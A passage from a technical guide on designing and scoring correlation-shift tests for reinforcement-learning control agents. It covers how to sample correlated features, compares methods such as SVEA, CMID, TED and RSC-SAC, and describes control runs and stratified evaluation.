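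Rare episodes may also drop out of the agent's replay buffer, a store of recent experience used for learning. Dunion and colleagues' agents use a buffer that holds 100,000 transitions. They repeat each action for several simulator steps: eight in cartpole, two in finger spin and four in the other two tasks. If the buffer stores one transition for each choice of action, it holds 800 cartpole episodes but only 200 of finger spin. At $p=0.95$, about 40 of the cartpole episodes and ten of the finger-spin episodes would be rare. At $p=0.99$, those numbers would fall to eight and two, and a given rare combination would be missing from the finger-spin buffer more than a third of the time. The same $p$ can therefore be harsher in one task than in another.

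To separate the two effects, a designer can hold the number of rare episodes constant while changing their share. Five thousand episodes at $p=0.99$ contain as many rare ones as a thousand at $p=0.95$. The buffer has to grow in proportion, or it will discard the older rare episodes before the agent can learn from them.

The training method must also leave $p$ unchanged. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study methods in which an adversary picks the training levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible policy. For an agent that relies on colour, those levels have the rare combinations, so the adversary would make them common. A designer who wants to know how an agent copes with $p=0.95$ should therefore not use these methods in that run. They are still a promising remedy, because in theory a policy that nearly minimises its worst-case shortfall stays near-optimal under any mixture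 of the same levels. In their grid-world experiments, the methods were more robust than training on a fixed distribution, though they sometimes still failed.

### Why perfect correlation is a different question

At $p=1$ every A is blue and every B is green, so choosing by shape and choosing by colour lead to the same action in every training episode and earn the same return. The reward does not favour either policy, however long training lasts. In the terms of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, $\alpha$ is zero, so even a perfect optimiser may return the policy that follows colour.

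A test after such training measures which rule the learner is biased towards. This can be useful to know, since designers often have data with no counterexamples. But an agent that fails had no evidence against its rule, and one that passes may do so for an incidental reason, such as an augmentation that scrambles colours. Objectives based on CMI also become ineffective, because colour is constant once the body is known. Conditioning on the body therefore removes any dependence that colour could create between components, whichever component stores it. The adversarial remedy also fails if the simulator cannot produce a counterexample.

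In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), agents playing the video game CoinRun learned to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was somewhere else, they ran competently to the end and often missed it. Agents missed it less often when a larger share of training levels had the coin placed at random. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication that varied the range of coin positions instead. An agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could find them anywhere at test. A modest break in the correlation was enough in that replication, but CoinRun is not a continuous control task, and moving the coin to the middle of the level puts it in a new position as well as breaking the correlation.

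Several of the tests in the previous section also have $p=1$. Ding and colleagues allowed no exceptions to their pairings, and Lin and colleagues describe their shifted Lift task as having unseen combinations of position and colour. Results from these tests are not directly comparable with those from $p=0.95$.

### Features with a continuous range

Two body lengths and two colours are convenient, but a designer may want a pole of any length within a range and a colour anywhere between green and blue. One method starts from two independent standard normal numbers $e_1$ and $e_2$ and sets

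$$x=e_1,\qquad y=\rho\,e_1+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,e_2.$$

The pair $(x,y)$ follows a bivariate normal distribution with correlation $\rho$. Applying the normal cumulative distribution function $\Phi$ to each number gives values spread evenly between 0 and 1, which the environment can rescale to the desired ranges, for example $\ell=\ell_{\min}+\Phi(x)(\ell_{\max}-\ell_{\min})$ for length. At test the designer replaces $\rho$ with $-\rho$ or with 0. Lengths and colours remain evenly spread in all three cases. The mutual information between length and colour is $-\tfrac12\log_2(1-\rho^2)$, about 1.20 bits at $\rho=0.9$.

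A correlation that looks moderate can be effectively perfect at the extremes, leaving some combinations almost absent from training. With $\rho=0.9$, fewer than one training episode in a million combines a pole from the longest 16% with a colour from the greenest 16%. After the sign flips, about 12% of episodes do. Mixing in some independent draws fixes this without changing either marginal distribution. If length and colour are drawn independently in one training episode in ten, the combination occurs about once in 400 episodes, and the overall correlation between $x$ and $y$ falls to 0.81.

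### More than two features

The designer can correlate several binary features through a hidden common cause. At each reset, the environment tosses a coin $c=\pm1$, and each feature independently copies $c$ with probability $r$ and takes the opposite value otherwise. Every pair of features then has correlation $(2r-1)^2$. Funke and colleagues also define strength by the pairwise correlation in their classification task with several attributes.

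The number of rare combinations grows quickly with the number of features. Three features with pairwise correlation 0.9 all agree in 92.5% of episodes, and the other six combinations make up the remaining 7.5%. In 1,000 episodes, each of those six appears about 12 times.

The designer also cannot reverse the correlation between every pair of features at once. If length disagrees with pole colour and pole colour disagrees with floor colour, length and floor colour must agree. For three evenly split binary features, the lowest correlation that all pairs can share is −1/3. The designer can instead reverse the relevant feature's correlation with all the irrelevant ones and leave the irrelevant ones correlated with each other. To find out which irrelevant feature an agent uses, the designer can flip one of them at a time.

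### A wrapper that samples the combination

The following pseudocode implements the two-by-two case. It wraps an existing environment and draws a new combination at each reset.

```text
class CorrelatedFeatures:

    init(env, common_prob, seed):
        rng   = new random generator(seed)   # used for nothing else
        usual = {A: blue,  B: green}
        other = {A: green, B: blue}

    reset():
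        body = A if rng.uniform() < 0.5 else B
        if rng.uniform() < common_prob:
            colour = usual[body]
        else:
            colour = other[body]
        env.load_body(body)
        env.set_colour(colour)
        write (body, colour) to log          # never to the observation
        return env.reset()

    step(action):
        return env.step(action)

train        = CorrelatedFeatures(env_1, 0.95, seed_1)
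reversed     = CorrelatedFeatures(env_2, 0.05, seed_2)
uncorrelated = CorrelatedFeatures(env_3, 0.50, seed_3)
```

The separate random generator keeps the choice of combination independent of the starting pose. The designer can use the log to check the four frequencies before training and to break down returns by combination afterwards. For continuous features, the normal draws replace the lines in `reset` that set body and colour.

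### Two published strength sweeps

Dunion and colleagues repeated the reversed cartpole test at several values of $p$. SVEA's return after the reversal fell as the correlation grew stronger. The version with the CMI objective generalised well until $p$ reached 0.99, where its return also dropped but stayed well above SVEA's. They plot the sweep as learning curves and give no table of values. The returns of 233.1 and 746.0 given above come from their main experiment, at $p=0.95$.

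SVEA may decline partly because the reversed test becomes harsher as $p$ rises in training. The test then contains more of the rare combinations. The invented agent that chooses by colour scores 330 at $p=0.80$ and 206.5 at $p=0.99$, although its behaviour never changes. A sweep would be easier to interpret if every agent also faced the same uncorrelated test. The CMI version's drop at $p=0.99$ also has another possible explanation, which is that the cartpole buffer then holds about eight rare episodes by the count above, perhaps too few for any method to learn from.

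How visible the relevant feature is also affects the results of such a sweep. In Funke and colleagues' linear example, the ordinary predictor's performance fell most under a correlation shift when the training correlation was strong and the noise was intermediate. In a similar test with pairs of handwritten digits, they covered parts of the images because a classifier would have gained little from the correlation if the digits were clean. If a control agent shows no drop at $p=0.95$, its designer should check whether the body's shape was very easy to read.

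Lin and colleagues also report results by "spurious level", but they vary the number of confounders, the hidden causes that create correlations, up to eight times the original number. They compared their algorithm BECAUSE with MOPO, an offline method that learns a model of the environment and avoids actions whose outcome the model cannot predict with confidence. BECAUSE had the higher success rate at every level, and its lead widened as they added confounders. With the original number of confounders, success rates across the nine shifted tasks averaged 43.0% for BECAUSE and 28.1% for MOPO, over ten training runs each.

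More confounders give an agent more misleading correlations to learn, but each correlation may be as strong as before. These results therefore do not show how either method responds to $p$. A sweep over $p$ in the Lift task would need recordings in which a few cubes have the unusual colour for their position.

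## Choosing the agents and control runs to compare

A low return after a correlation shift can have several causes, and one agent's result is rarely enough to identify the cause. A designer can narrow the possibilities by comparing agents that differ in one known respect, then repeating the training with one part of the environment changed. Two published comparisons provide a starting point. Dunion and colleagues ran five agents on their coloured Control Suite tasks, which use images, and Ding and colleagues ran eight on their driving and robot-arm tasks, which use state vectors.

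### Soft actor-critic, the base agent

Both comparisons start from soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous control. SAC trains a critic, $Q(o,a)$, which estimates the discounted sum of rewards that will follow action $a$, and an actor, which is the policy. The critic minimises

$$L_Q=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q(o_t,a_t)-r_t-\gamma\bar V(o_{t+1})\big)^2\Big],$$

where $\bar V$ is an estimate of the value of the next observation. The actor favours actions that the critic rates highly, with a bonus for keeping its choices random so that it goes on exploring. SAC trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates, because a single critic tends to overestimate. In the image experiments, actor and critic share one encoder.

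Neither loss depends on how the encoder arranges information, and, as calculated earlier, an agent that relies on colour loses very little return in training. SAC should therefore fail the test whenever the spurious feature is easier to read. If it passes, the test is probably too easy to be useful for comparing remedies.

### Image augmentation: DrQ and SVEA

DrQ and SVEA add image augmentation to this base. DrQ averages the critic's estimates and targets over several altered copies of each image. SVEA averages the critic's loss on the original image and its loss on an altered copy. Both losses use the same target, computed from the unaltered next image. The actor trains only on unaltered images.

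Augmentation protects against a correlation only if it changes the spurious feature and leaves the relevant one alone. The only augmentation setting that Dunion and colleagues list is a padding of four pixels, which suggests small random shifts of the image. Shifting a blue pole by four pixels leaves it blue, so these shifts give neither agent specific protection when the correlation changes. Random recolouring would make colour useless in half of SVEA's critic loss. A run with recolouring is worth adding, but the designer has to know in advance that colour is the spurious feature. Recolouring would not help with other correlations, such as one between pole length and cart width.

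### Contrastive learning: CURL

CURL trains the encoder to give similar vectors to two altered copies of the same image and different vectors to copies of different images. In a batch of cartpole images, colour rules out about half of the wrong matches, so this objective encourages the encoder to keep colour. It also encourages the encoder to keep length, but the loss does not depend on whether colour and length share a component. CURL will therefore probably retain both features and leave the policy free to rely on colour.

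### Disentanglement by independence: TED

Temporal Disentanglement (TED) is an extra training objective that tries to put separate features into separate components of the agent's representation. In *Temporal Disentanglement of Representations for Improved Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Dunion, McInroe and colleagues (2022) train a classifier to distinguish consecutive observations from pairs taken from different episodes and from non-consecutive pairs within the same episode. The pairs from different episodes push the encoder to record features that stay fixed in an episode, such as colour. Those features can't show whether two observations from the same episode are consecutive, so the pairs from the same episode push the encoder to also record features that change over time.

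The classifier's score is a sum with one term per component,

$$y(z,z')=c+\sum_i g_i(z^i,z'^i),$$

where each $g_i$ has a simple fixed form. The classifier never looks at two components together, so it works best when each component can be judged alone. The classifier loss is a cross-entropy in which consecutive pairs count double, because there are two non-consecutive pairs for each of them. (The printed formula has a minus sign in front of the term for non-consecutive pairs where a cross-entropy needs a plus.)

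A calculation shows why this breaks down when features are correlated. Suppose one component records the body and another the colour, and two observations match in both. With uncorrelated features, each combination has probability 0.25, so a match on it is $1/0.25=4$ times as frequent among consecutive pairs as among pairs from different episodes. Each feature alone gives a factor of 2, and the two terms combine to the correct 4. At a correlation strength of 0.95, the correct factor is $1/0.475\approx2.1$ for a common combination and $1/0.025=40$ for a rare one. No sum of a body term and a colour term can produce both values, but a single component with a different value for each combination could, if $g_i$ were flexible enough. The objective therefore rewards some mixing of colour and body once the two are correlated. The real $g_i$ is less flexible than that, so the calculation shows a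 tendency and does not prove that TED must fail.

An older agent, DARLA, has the same weakness. According to *Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, a summary by the researchers behind TED, DARLA first learns its representation from images collected in advance, with a penalty that favours independent components, then learns to act.

### Why independence cannot separate correlated features

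Funke and colleagues proved that if two features share any information, and an encoder stores them in parts $z_1$ and $z_2$ that share none, then at least one part has lost information about its feature. This happened in the linear example in the first section, where the predictor made its estimates independent by subtracting 0.46 times the other quantity's measurement from each, which made both estimates worse.

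Their alternative is to require

$$I(z_1;z_2\mid s_1)=0\quad\text{and}\quad I(z_1;z_2\mid s_2)=0,$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the true features. Say $s_1$ is length and $s_2$ is colour. A part that stores only length is compatible with this, because once the length is known the part has nothing more to add about colour. A part that mixes in colour is not. At strength 0.95, it would share 0.29 bits with the colour part even after the length is known.

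To train towards this condition, Funke and colleagues take a batch of labelled examples and, for each feature, group the examples that have the same value. Within each group, they keep the part of each example's vector that represents that feature and swap the remaining parts between examples. A discriminator network learns to distinguish the original vectors from the recombined ones, and the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. The method works for features with a few discrete values and needs labels, which a control agent usually lacks.

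### CMID: replacing labels with the past

Conditional Mutual Information for Disentanglement (CMID), the method of Dunion and colleagues, keeps the exchange and the discriminator but conditions on the agent's history. They justify this with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. In this graph, each component of the representation has one state feature as its cause. The features at one step influence the action, which influences the features at the next step. Two components can therefore be correlated through a chain of arrows that runs back through earlier steps.

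Conditioning on the earlier actions blocks part of that chain but creates a new link. Several features influence each action, and knowing a common effect makes its causes informative about each other, as in the earlier example of the two coins. The conditioning set must therefore also include one of the causes. The set that Dunion and colleagues derive for component $n$ is its own history together with the history of actions:

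$$z^n_t\perp z^{m}_t\;\big|\;z^n_{0:t-1},\,a_{0:t-1}.$$

The symbol $\perp$ means "is independent of". The argument uses the component's history in place of the true feature's history, so its strength depends on how accurately the component tracks that feature.

The full history is large. In cartpole, where the agent makes 125 decisions per episode, the set would contain about 7,000 numbers by the last one. Dunion and colleagues therefore condition on the previous step alone, $c^n_t=(z^n_{t-1},a_{t-1})$, and minimise

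$$I\big(z^n_t;\,z^{-n}_t\mid z^n_{t-1},a_{t-1}\big)$$

for every component, where $z^{-n}_t$ stands for the other 55 components.

### Nearest neighbours and the two losses

Conditional mutual information compares how the components occur together with how they would occur if component $n$ were independent of the rest, given $c^n_t$. Replay data provide examples of the actual joint distribution. To approximate the conditionally independent distribution, the method finds the five transitions in the batch whose previous value of component $n$ and previous action are closest to those of the current transition. It then keeps $z^n_t$ and takes the other 55 components from one of these neighbours. Because the neighbour's previous value and action are similar, the new vector is approximately a draw from the conditionally independent distribution.

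The discriminator $D$ receives the vector, real or permuted, along with the conditioning values. If its output after the sigmoid function $\sigma$ is the probability that the vector is real, the two losses are

$$L_D=-\frac1N\sum_n\Big[\log\sigma\big(D(z_t,c^n_t)\big)+\log\Big(1-\sigma\big(D(z^{\text{perm},n}_t,c^n_t)\big)\Big)\Big],$$

$$L_A=-\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_n\log\Big(1-\sigma\big(D(z_t,c^n_t)\big)\Big).$$

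Minimising $L_D$ trains the discriminator to label real vectors 1 and permuted vectors 0. Minimising $L_A$ trains the encoder to make real vectors look permuted. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much $L_A$ counts relative to the reinforcement learning loss.

Dunion and colleagues print both formulas without the leading minus sign and say that they minimise them. Taken literally, this reverses the labels, so that 0 means real and 1 means permuted, and the encoder still works against the discriminator. It also leaves both losses without a lower limit, so they probably intended the version above. A reimplementation can use either convention as long as both losses use the same one. Changing the sign of only one would train the encoder to help the discriminator.

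One training step runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of 128 transitions, each with the previous image, the previous action and the current image.
2. Update the actor, critic and encoder with the ordinary SVEA losses.
3. Encode the current images with the encoder, and the previous images with a momentum encoder, a copy whose weights follow the encoder's slowly.
4. For each of the 56 components, find the neighbours, build the permuted vectors and add up the discriminator's loss.
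5. Update the discriminator to reduce $L_D$.
6. Update the encoder to reduce $L_A$, again summed over all components.

SVEA encodes three consecutive frames together, while CMID encodes each frame separately and gives the actor and critic the three resulting vectors. CMID separates the frames because an encoder given a stack can find velocity as well as position. Velocity causes position, so the two are not conditionally independent.

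### Ablations and cost

Dunion and colleagues tested the parts of CMID on cartpole, reversing the correlation after training, and report the results only as learning curves. A variant that minimised unconditional mutual information did worse than CMID in training and after the reversal, as expected from the argument about independence. Conditioning on two or three earlier steps slowed learning. Lowering $\alpha$ from 0.5 reduced returns before and after the reversal, and raising it made the task harder to learn. Without the momentum encoder, CMID still improved on SVEA, but by less and with more variation between runs.

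Dunion and colleagues also adapted the method of Funke and colleagues by giving the agent the true state features as labels. CMID did better than this variant too, which is surprising because labels give more direct information than a component's past. Dunion and colleagues attribute the result to the difficulty of training a classifier for each feature while also training everything else. That is plausible, but it means the comparison is weak evidence about which conditioning set is better in principle.

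CMID increased run time by 67% on average, mainly because of the neighbour search. If computing time is limited, a fair comparison would let the base agent train for 67% more steps. A second fair comparison would set $\alpha$ to zero but keep encoding each frame separately. CMID's actor can use three vectors of 56 numbers, while SVEA's has only one, and this second run is needed to tell whether the extra capacity accounts for part of the gain.

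The weight $\alpha$ was 0.5 in cartpole and 0.1 in the other three tasks, after a grid search over CMID's settings. A designer who runs such a search should choose the settings by the agent's return in training, or by its return under a different shift from the one in the final test. Otherwise, the settings are tuned using information from the test.

### What the criterion does to features that never change

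Body shape and colour stay fixed throughout an episode, and this raises a problem for CMID. Suppose a component stores some mixture of body and colour and nothing else. Its value at each step equals its value at the step before. Once the previous value is known, nothing about the current one remains uncertain, so

$$I\big(z^n_t;z^{-n}_t\mid z^n_{t-1},a_{t-1}\big)\;\le\;H\big(z^n_t\mid z^n_{t-1},a_{t-1}\big)=0,$$

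where $H$ is the remaining uncertainty. The criterion is already at its minimum, however many fixed features the component mixes. The version with labels would register 0.29 bits for the same mixture. TED has the opposite combination of properties, since it trains directly on features that stay fixed but assumes that they are independent.

In its exact form, then, CMID's objective does not encourage the encoder to separate a constant colour signal from a constant length signal. But CMID's returns in cartpole after the shift were far above SVEA's, so something else must have helped. One possibility is that length rarely reaches the encoder as a constant, because it affects where the tip of the pole appears, and that changes with every swing. A component that tracks the tip varies over time, so the criterion applies to it. If colour also shifts that component's value, then knowing the colour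 from elsewhere helps to predict the tip's next position, and the objective pushes colour out of the component. The policy could then read length from components that no longer depend on colour.

Another possible explanation is that the neighbours are poor matches. At strength 0.95, a batch of 128 transitions contains on average about three of each rare combination. Almost 80% of the time, a transition with a green body A will share that combination with fewer than five others in the batch, so at least one of its five neighbours must show a different body or colour. The discriminator can then detect permuted vectors in which one component implies green and another implies blue. This penalises the encoder for spreading colour over several components, but the penalty results from the small batch, not from the conditional mutual information. To measure this effect, a designer could compute the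 CMID losses on batches of 1,280 and keep the rest of the training the same. If the advantage shrank as the matches improved, imperfect matching would be part of the explanation.

A perfectly separated representation would also fail to reach zero. Pole length affects how fast the angle changes, so a component for length helps predict the next angle even when the last angle and action are known. CMID's graph assumes features do not influence each other in this way, and *Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning* lists causal links between features as an open problem. These points make it unsafe to credit an improvement to separated features without inspecting the representation, though they do not undermine the measured returns.

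### Robust Markov decision processes

Other methods aim to train policies that do well in the worst case. A robust MDP replaces the single transition rule $P^0$ with the set of all rules within some distance $\sigma$ of it, and the goal is to find the policy with the highest return under the least favourable rule. Ding and colleagues approximated this by adding noise to the states during training, drawn from a normal distribution for one agent and a uniform distribution for another. A third agent, ATLA, trains an adversary to choose the most harmful disturbance within a limit.

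These agents guard against small errors in any direction, with some success. When Ding and colleagues added normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the cube-lifting task, an agent trained with that noise kept 96% of SAC's noise-free return, while SAC itself kept 77%. A correlation shift such as repainting a cube from green to red makes a large change in one component and leaves the others unchanged. Noise small enough to leave the task learnable will almost never produce such a change, and noise large enough to do so would also scramble the cube's position. These agents probably won't perform well under a correlation shift, so comparing against them helps test whether a remedy for spurious correlation does more than add general robustness.

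There are more specific reasons to expect the other three baselines to succeed. DBC gives similar vectors to states that lead to similar rewards and futures, so it should discard colour. If position fully determines colour, though, the training data never include two cubes in the same place with different colours, so DBC has no direct evidence that colour is irrelevant. The agent labelled "Active" seeks out transitions it is uncertain about, which helps only if the environment can produce the rare combinations. MoCoDA creates new training data by recombining parts of the state that evolve separately. It relies on a causal graph to identify those parts, and Ding and colleagues gave it an approximate graph instead of the true one.

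### RSC-SAC: making the rare combinations

Ding and colleagues built their own agent, RSC-SAC, to guard against changes in the hidden cause behind a correlation. The agent cannot observe that cause, so the algorithm imitates the effect of changing it:

1. The agent acts as usual and stores each transition.
2. From each training batch, the algorithm selects a share $\beta$ of the transitions to modify.
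3. In each selected state $s_t$, it picks one component $i$ at random and replaces its value with that of another sample $s_k$ from the batch, chosen to maximise

$$\frac{\lVert s^i_t-s^i_k\rVert^2}{\sum_{j\ne i}\lVert s^j_t-s^j_k\rVert^2}.$$

4. A learned model predicts the next state and the reward that would follow from the modified state and the original action.
5. SAC trains on the mixture of real and modified transitions.

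To illustrate the ratio with made-up numbers, suppose a green cube is at position −0.1, with green coded as 0 and red as 1. If colour is the chosen component, a red cube at 0.1 scores $1/0.04=25$ and a red cube at 0.4 scores $1/0.25=4$. The algorithm takes the colour from the higher-scoring cube and produces a red cube on the left, a combination that never appeared in training. Measuring position in centimetres would let it dominate the denominator, so a designer should bring all components to a similar scale.

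Most of the risk is in the fourth step, because the true outcome of a modified state is unknown. The model contains a matrix of zeros and ones that records which parts of the state and action affect which parts of the next state and the reward. A penalty on the number of ones pushes the model to drop inputs it does not need. If it drops the link from colour to the cube's movement, it will predict correctly that the red cube responds like a green one. Otherwise, it may predict false outcomes that teach the policy the spurious correlation. In the driving task with an aggressive driver, removing the matrix halved the agent's return after the shift.

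The share $\beta$ of modified transitions also needs tuning. At 1%, the agent behaved like plain SAC. Between 20% and 70%, it did well with and without the shift, and above 80% it failed in both cases. RSC-SAC should cope with a distraction correlation, where one feature is irrelevant, if its model learns to ignore that feature. It may also cope with a composition correlation, because the swap gives the policy new pairs of relevant features to train on, though only in transitions simulated by the model.

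### What the theorem behind RSC-SAC shows

Ding and colleagues support this design with a theorem comparing the best policy under a robust MDP with the best policy under their own formulation, in which the distribution of the hidden cause may change. The proof uses one small example. The agent starts in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step and chooses between two actions. In training, the first action keeps it in a rewarded state for the remaining $T-1$ steps, and the second traps it in an unrewarded state. If the hidden cause takes its other value, the outcomes swap.

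A robust MDP lets a disturbance spoil either action equally, so the first action remains the better choice however large the disturbance. A policy that guards against a change in the hidden cause instead chooses between the actions by tossing a fair coin. With $T=101$, this policy has an average return of 51 whatever value the hidden cause takes. The policy that chooses the first action has a return of 101 in training, but its average falls to 26 if the hidden cause takes its new value three times out of four.

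According to the theorem, in some problems ordinary robustness leads to the wrong policy at every setting, while robustness to the hidden cause does not. The theorem compares ideal policies and does not show that RSC-SAC finds the better one. The example in the proof also contains no misleading cue, so the better policy hedges, whereas an agent facing a red cube on the left has to learn which feature to use. The proof also has a gap, because the theorem covers any limit above 1/2 on how much the hidden cause's distribution may change, but the proof uses a change of 3/4, which smaller limits would rule out. A different example would probably fix this.

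### Agents from 2025 and 2026

T2RD fits the coloured tasks best of the newer methods. It was introduced in *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), and it splits each image's representation into content and style and passes only the content to SAC. It alters each image either by blending in another picture or by filtering it with random weights, which changes its colours. Three losses train the split. The first requires the altered image's content to match the original's. The second requires the original representation to be recoverable from the altered image's content and the original's style. The third requires the content and the action to predict the next image's content.

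Random filtering changes the pole's colour but not its length, so colour should end up in the style part, where the policy cannot use it. The last loss partly counteracts this, because a colour that indicates length also helps to predict how the pole will move. If the correlation involved a feature that neither alteration changes, such as the width of the cart, nothing would train T2RD to treat it as style. Wang and colleagues evaluate the method on unseen visual environments, so a correlation-shift test would be new evidence. Running T2RD on one colour correlation and one shape correlation would show how much of its robustness comes from the augmentations.

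Action-Controllable Factorization is a poorer fit. In *From Pixels to Factors*, Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris (2025) separate features by comparing what happens after each action with what happens when the agent does nothing. In their example, a lamp has one switch for power and another for colour, and pressing each in turn reveals two features. They exclude properties that no action affects, such as the lamp's shape and weight, and this would also rule out the length and colour of a pole. The method also needs a finite list of actions and a "do nothing" action, and its tests use grid worlds, so it would need considerable changes to be used in a continuous control comparison.

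Work on conditional mutual information has also continued outside reinforcement learning. *CAD-VAE* (2025) describes an image model for fairness research that learns one code for the target, one for a sensitive attribute, and a third for what the two have in common. It minimises the conditional mutual information between the first two codes, given the third. The model is not an agent, but the idea might suit features that stay fixed in an episode, because a shared code need not determine those features completely, whereas their own previous values do.

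### Control runs

Some control runs belong in every comparison, at least for the base agent and for the best remedy.

**Training without the correlation.** The designer trains the same agent with all four combinations equally frequent and gives it the same tests. Funke and colleagues use a model trained on uncorrelated data as the reference line in their plots. If the agent also does badly after this training, the correlation is not its main problem. An agent can outperform this reference. In one of the cartpole experiments summarised in *Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, TED did better on new colours than an agent trained on those colours.

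**Testing without a shift.** Each trained agent should also be tested in new episodes that keep the training frequencies. In the robot-arm task of opening a door, DBC earned 1% of SAC's training return both with and without the shift. Its return didn't drop because it had not learned the task, so the result is not evidence of robustness. If agents keep learning after the shift, a copy of each should continue in the old environment for the same number of steps, to show how much of any later improvement comes from extra training alone.

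One control run removes the irrelevant feature, colour, either by painting every body the same colour or by deleting the colour component from the state vector. The agent then has to use shape. If its return stays high on both bodies, shape is visible enough and the agent can learn both policies, so a failure in the main test has to do with the presence of colour. If the return is low, the designer should reconsider the choice of features.

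**Matching the rarity.** Training without the correlation also gives the agent ten times as many episodes with a green body A as it gets at strength 0.95. A better return could come from that practice. The designer can separate the two by making one colour rare for both bodies:

| Combination | Correlated training | Green rare | Blue rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, blue | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.025 |
| A, green | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.475 |
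| B, blue | 0.025 | 0.475 | 0.025 |
| B, green | 0.475 | 0.025 | 0.475 |

In the two right-hand columns, colour is independent of the body. A green A appears exactly as often in the run with rare green as in correlated training, and a blue B appears exactly as often in the run with rare blue as in correlated training. If an agent handles a green A well after the rare-green run but badly after correlated training, lack of practice with a green A cannot explain the difference. A poor result after both is harder to interpret, because green is also rarer overall in the rare-green run than in correlated training.

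### Does greyscale remove the cue?

Converting the images to greyscale may not remove a colour cue, because the colours can still differ in brightness. This seems to have happened in the greyscale cartpole run of Dunion and colleagues, where CMID still generalised better than SVEA after the reversal. If greyscale had removed the cue, neither agent would have faced a shift.

Whether greyscale removes a colour cue depends on the two colours and the conversion formula. A common formula is a weighted sum of 0.299 times red, 0.587 times green and 0.114 times blue. On a scale from 0 to 255, it turns pure blue into 29 and pure green into 150, values an encoder can easily distinguish. A plain average of the three channels would turn both into 85. With the common formula, a dark green of intensity 50 would match pure blue.

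The greyscale run shows that the failure does not depend on hue, but it does not replace a run in which every body has the same colour. A designer using greyscale as a control should choose two colours of equal brightness and train a small classifier to guess the original colour from greyscale images of each body. If the classifier does better than chance, shading or the background still reveals the colour.

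## Running the test and scoring it

After training the agents and the control runs, the designer needs to measure how well each agent performs on each combination. Published tests on control tasks mostly report one average return per test environment. That average depends on the agent, the mix of combinations it met, and luck in training, so a good protocol has to separate these three effects.

### The protocol

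1. Train each agent at the training correlation for a number of steps fixed in advance.
2. Freeze it. Save the weights, switch off all learning, and replace the policy's random choice of action with its mean action.
3. Run the frozen agent on every combination and record the return of each episode.
4. To measure adaptation as well, load the saved weights, change the correlation and resume training. Pause at regular intervals to repeat step 3.

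Step 3 gives the zero-shot return. Kirk and colleagues use "zero-shot" strictly, to mean no training in the test environment and no data from it. Dunion and colleagues switch the correlation partway through a run and continue training, so their zero-shot return is the return at the switch. They report these values in tables because smoothing the learning curves loses information. Near the switch, a smoothed curve can mix returns from before and after it.

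The designer should also decide in advance which checkpoint, or saved copy of the agent, to score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) compared final performance with the best score reached during training on a set of Atari games. The choice between them changed the results by more than the actual difference between algorithms. In a correlation-shift test, picking the checkpoint that does best on rare combinations would also leak test information into training. Averaging over the last few checkpoints, as *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) does, is a safer way to reduce checkpoint noise.

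### What recovery after the shift shows

The zero-shot return shows how far the agent, as trained, depended on the old pairing. The adaptation curve shows how much new experience the agent needs to do well again. The curve matters for a robot that will keep learning after deployment, but it is weak evidence about the original representation because further training changes the encoder along with the policy. In a reversed environment, the agent can also recover by learning the opposite colour rule.

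The replay buffer also makes recovery after a reversal harder to interpret. In cartpole it holds about 800 episodes. If the agent keeps its buffer through a reversal, then 400 episodes later half the stored episodes have a correlation strength of 0.95 and half have 0.05. Colour and body are then uncorrelated across the whole buffer, which makes it close to the ideal training set for unlearning the colour rule. A quick recovery may therefore be due more to the buffer than to anything the agent learned before the switch.

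Freezing the encoder and retraining only the actor and critic is more informative. If the agent recovers on all four combinations, the old representation must have contained enough information about the body's shape. This does not show that shape and colour were in separate components, since a retrained policy can learn to separate them. If the agent recovers on the rare combinations but gets worse on the common ones, it has probably learned the opposite colour rule.

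### Balancing the evaluation episodes

If the designer draws ten evaluation episodes at $p=0.95$, the probability that none of them has a rare combination is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. The invented agent that earns 850 on common combinations and 200 on rare ones has a true average of 817.5, but about six in ten of these evaluations would average 850, and the rest would average 785 or less. In the reversed test, the same share of evaluations would contain no common combination.

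The remedy is stratified evaluation, which means running a fixed number of episodes on each combination and applying the weights afterwards. Let $\bar R_{\text{common}}$ be the mean return on the two common combinations and $\bar R_{\text{rare}}$ the mean on the two rare ones. For evenly split features, the average return at the training correlation is

$$\bar R=p\,\bar R_{\text{common}}+(1-p)\,\bar R_{\text{rare}}.$$

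Replacing $p$ with $1-p$ gives the reversed test, and replacing it with $1/2$ gives the uncorrelated one. Ten episodes on each combination, 40 in all, are therefore enough to estimate all three averages for a frozen agent. The designer should use the same ten starting poses for every combination, so that the episodes with a blue A and a green A differ only in colour.

Drawing the combination at random for each evaluation episode can add a lot of noise. Dunion and colleagues did this for 50 episodes, using the test probabilities. In the uncorrelated test, if an agent's returns on common and rare combinations differ by $g$, the random mix alone produces a standard error of $g/(2\sqrt{50})$. For SVEA on cartpole, where $g$ is roughly 308, this is 22 points, so the random mix could account for nearly all of the reported standard error of 21.

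### Working backwards from published averages

When a paper reports both tests, a reader can solve for the two means. With $V$ for the reversed return and $U$ for the uncorrelated one,

$$\bar R_{\text{common}}=\frac{2pU-V}{2p-1},\qquad \bar R_{\text{rare}}=\frac{V-2(1-p)U}{2p-1}.$$

An earlier section showed this calculation for SVEA with and without CMID. For the CMID version, it gave a common return above 1,000, which is impossible. The table shows the results for all five agents, with approximate standard errors that assume the errors in the two tests are independent.

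| Agent on cartpole | Implied common return | Implied rare return |
|---|---|---|
| SVEA | 525 ± 52 | 218 ± 28 |
| DrQ | 878 ± 119 | 166 ± 24 |
| CURL | 814 ± 181 | 233 ± 40 |
| SVEA with TED | 768 ± 306 | 567 ± 169 |
| SVEA with CMID | 1,026 ± 90 | 731 ± 86 |

The rare returns are more precise than the common returns because 95% of the episodes in the reversed test have a rare combination. The common returns depend on the difference between two noisy averages, and the formula magnifies that difference.

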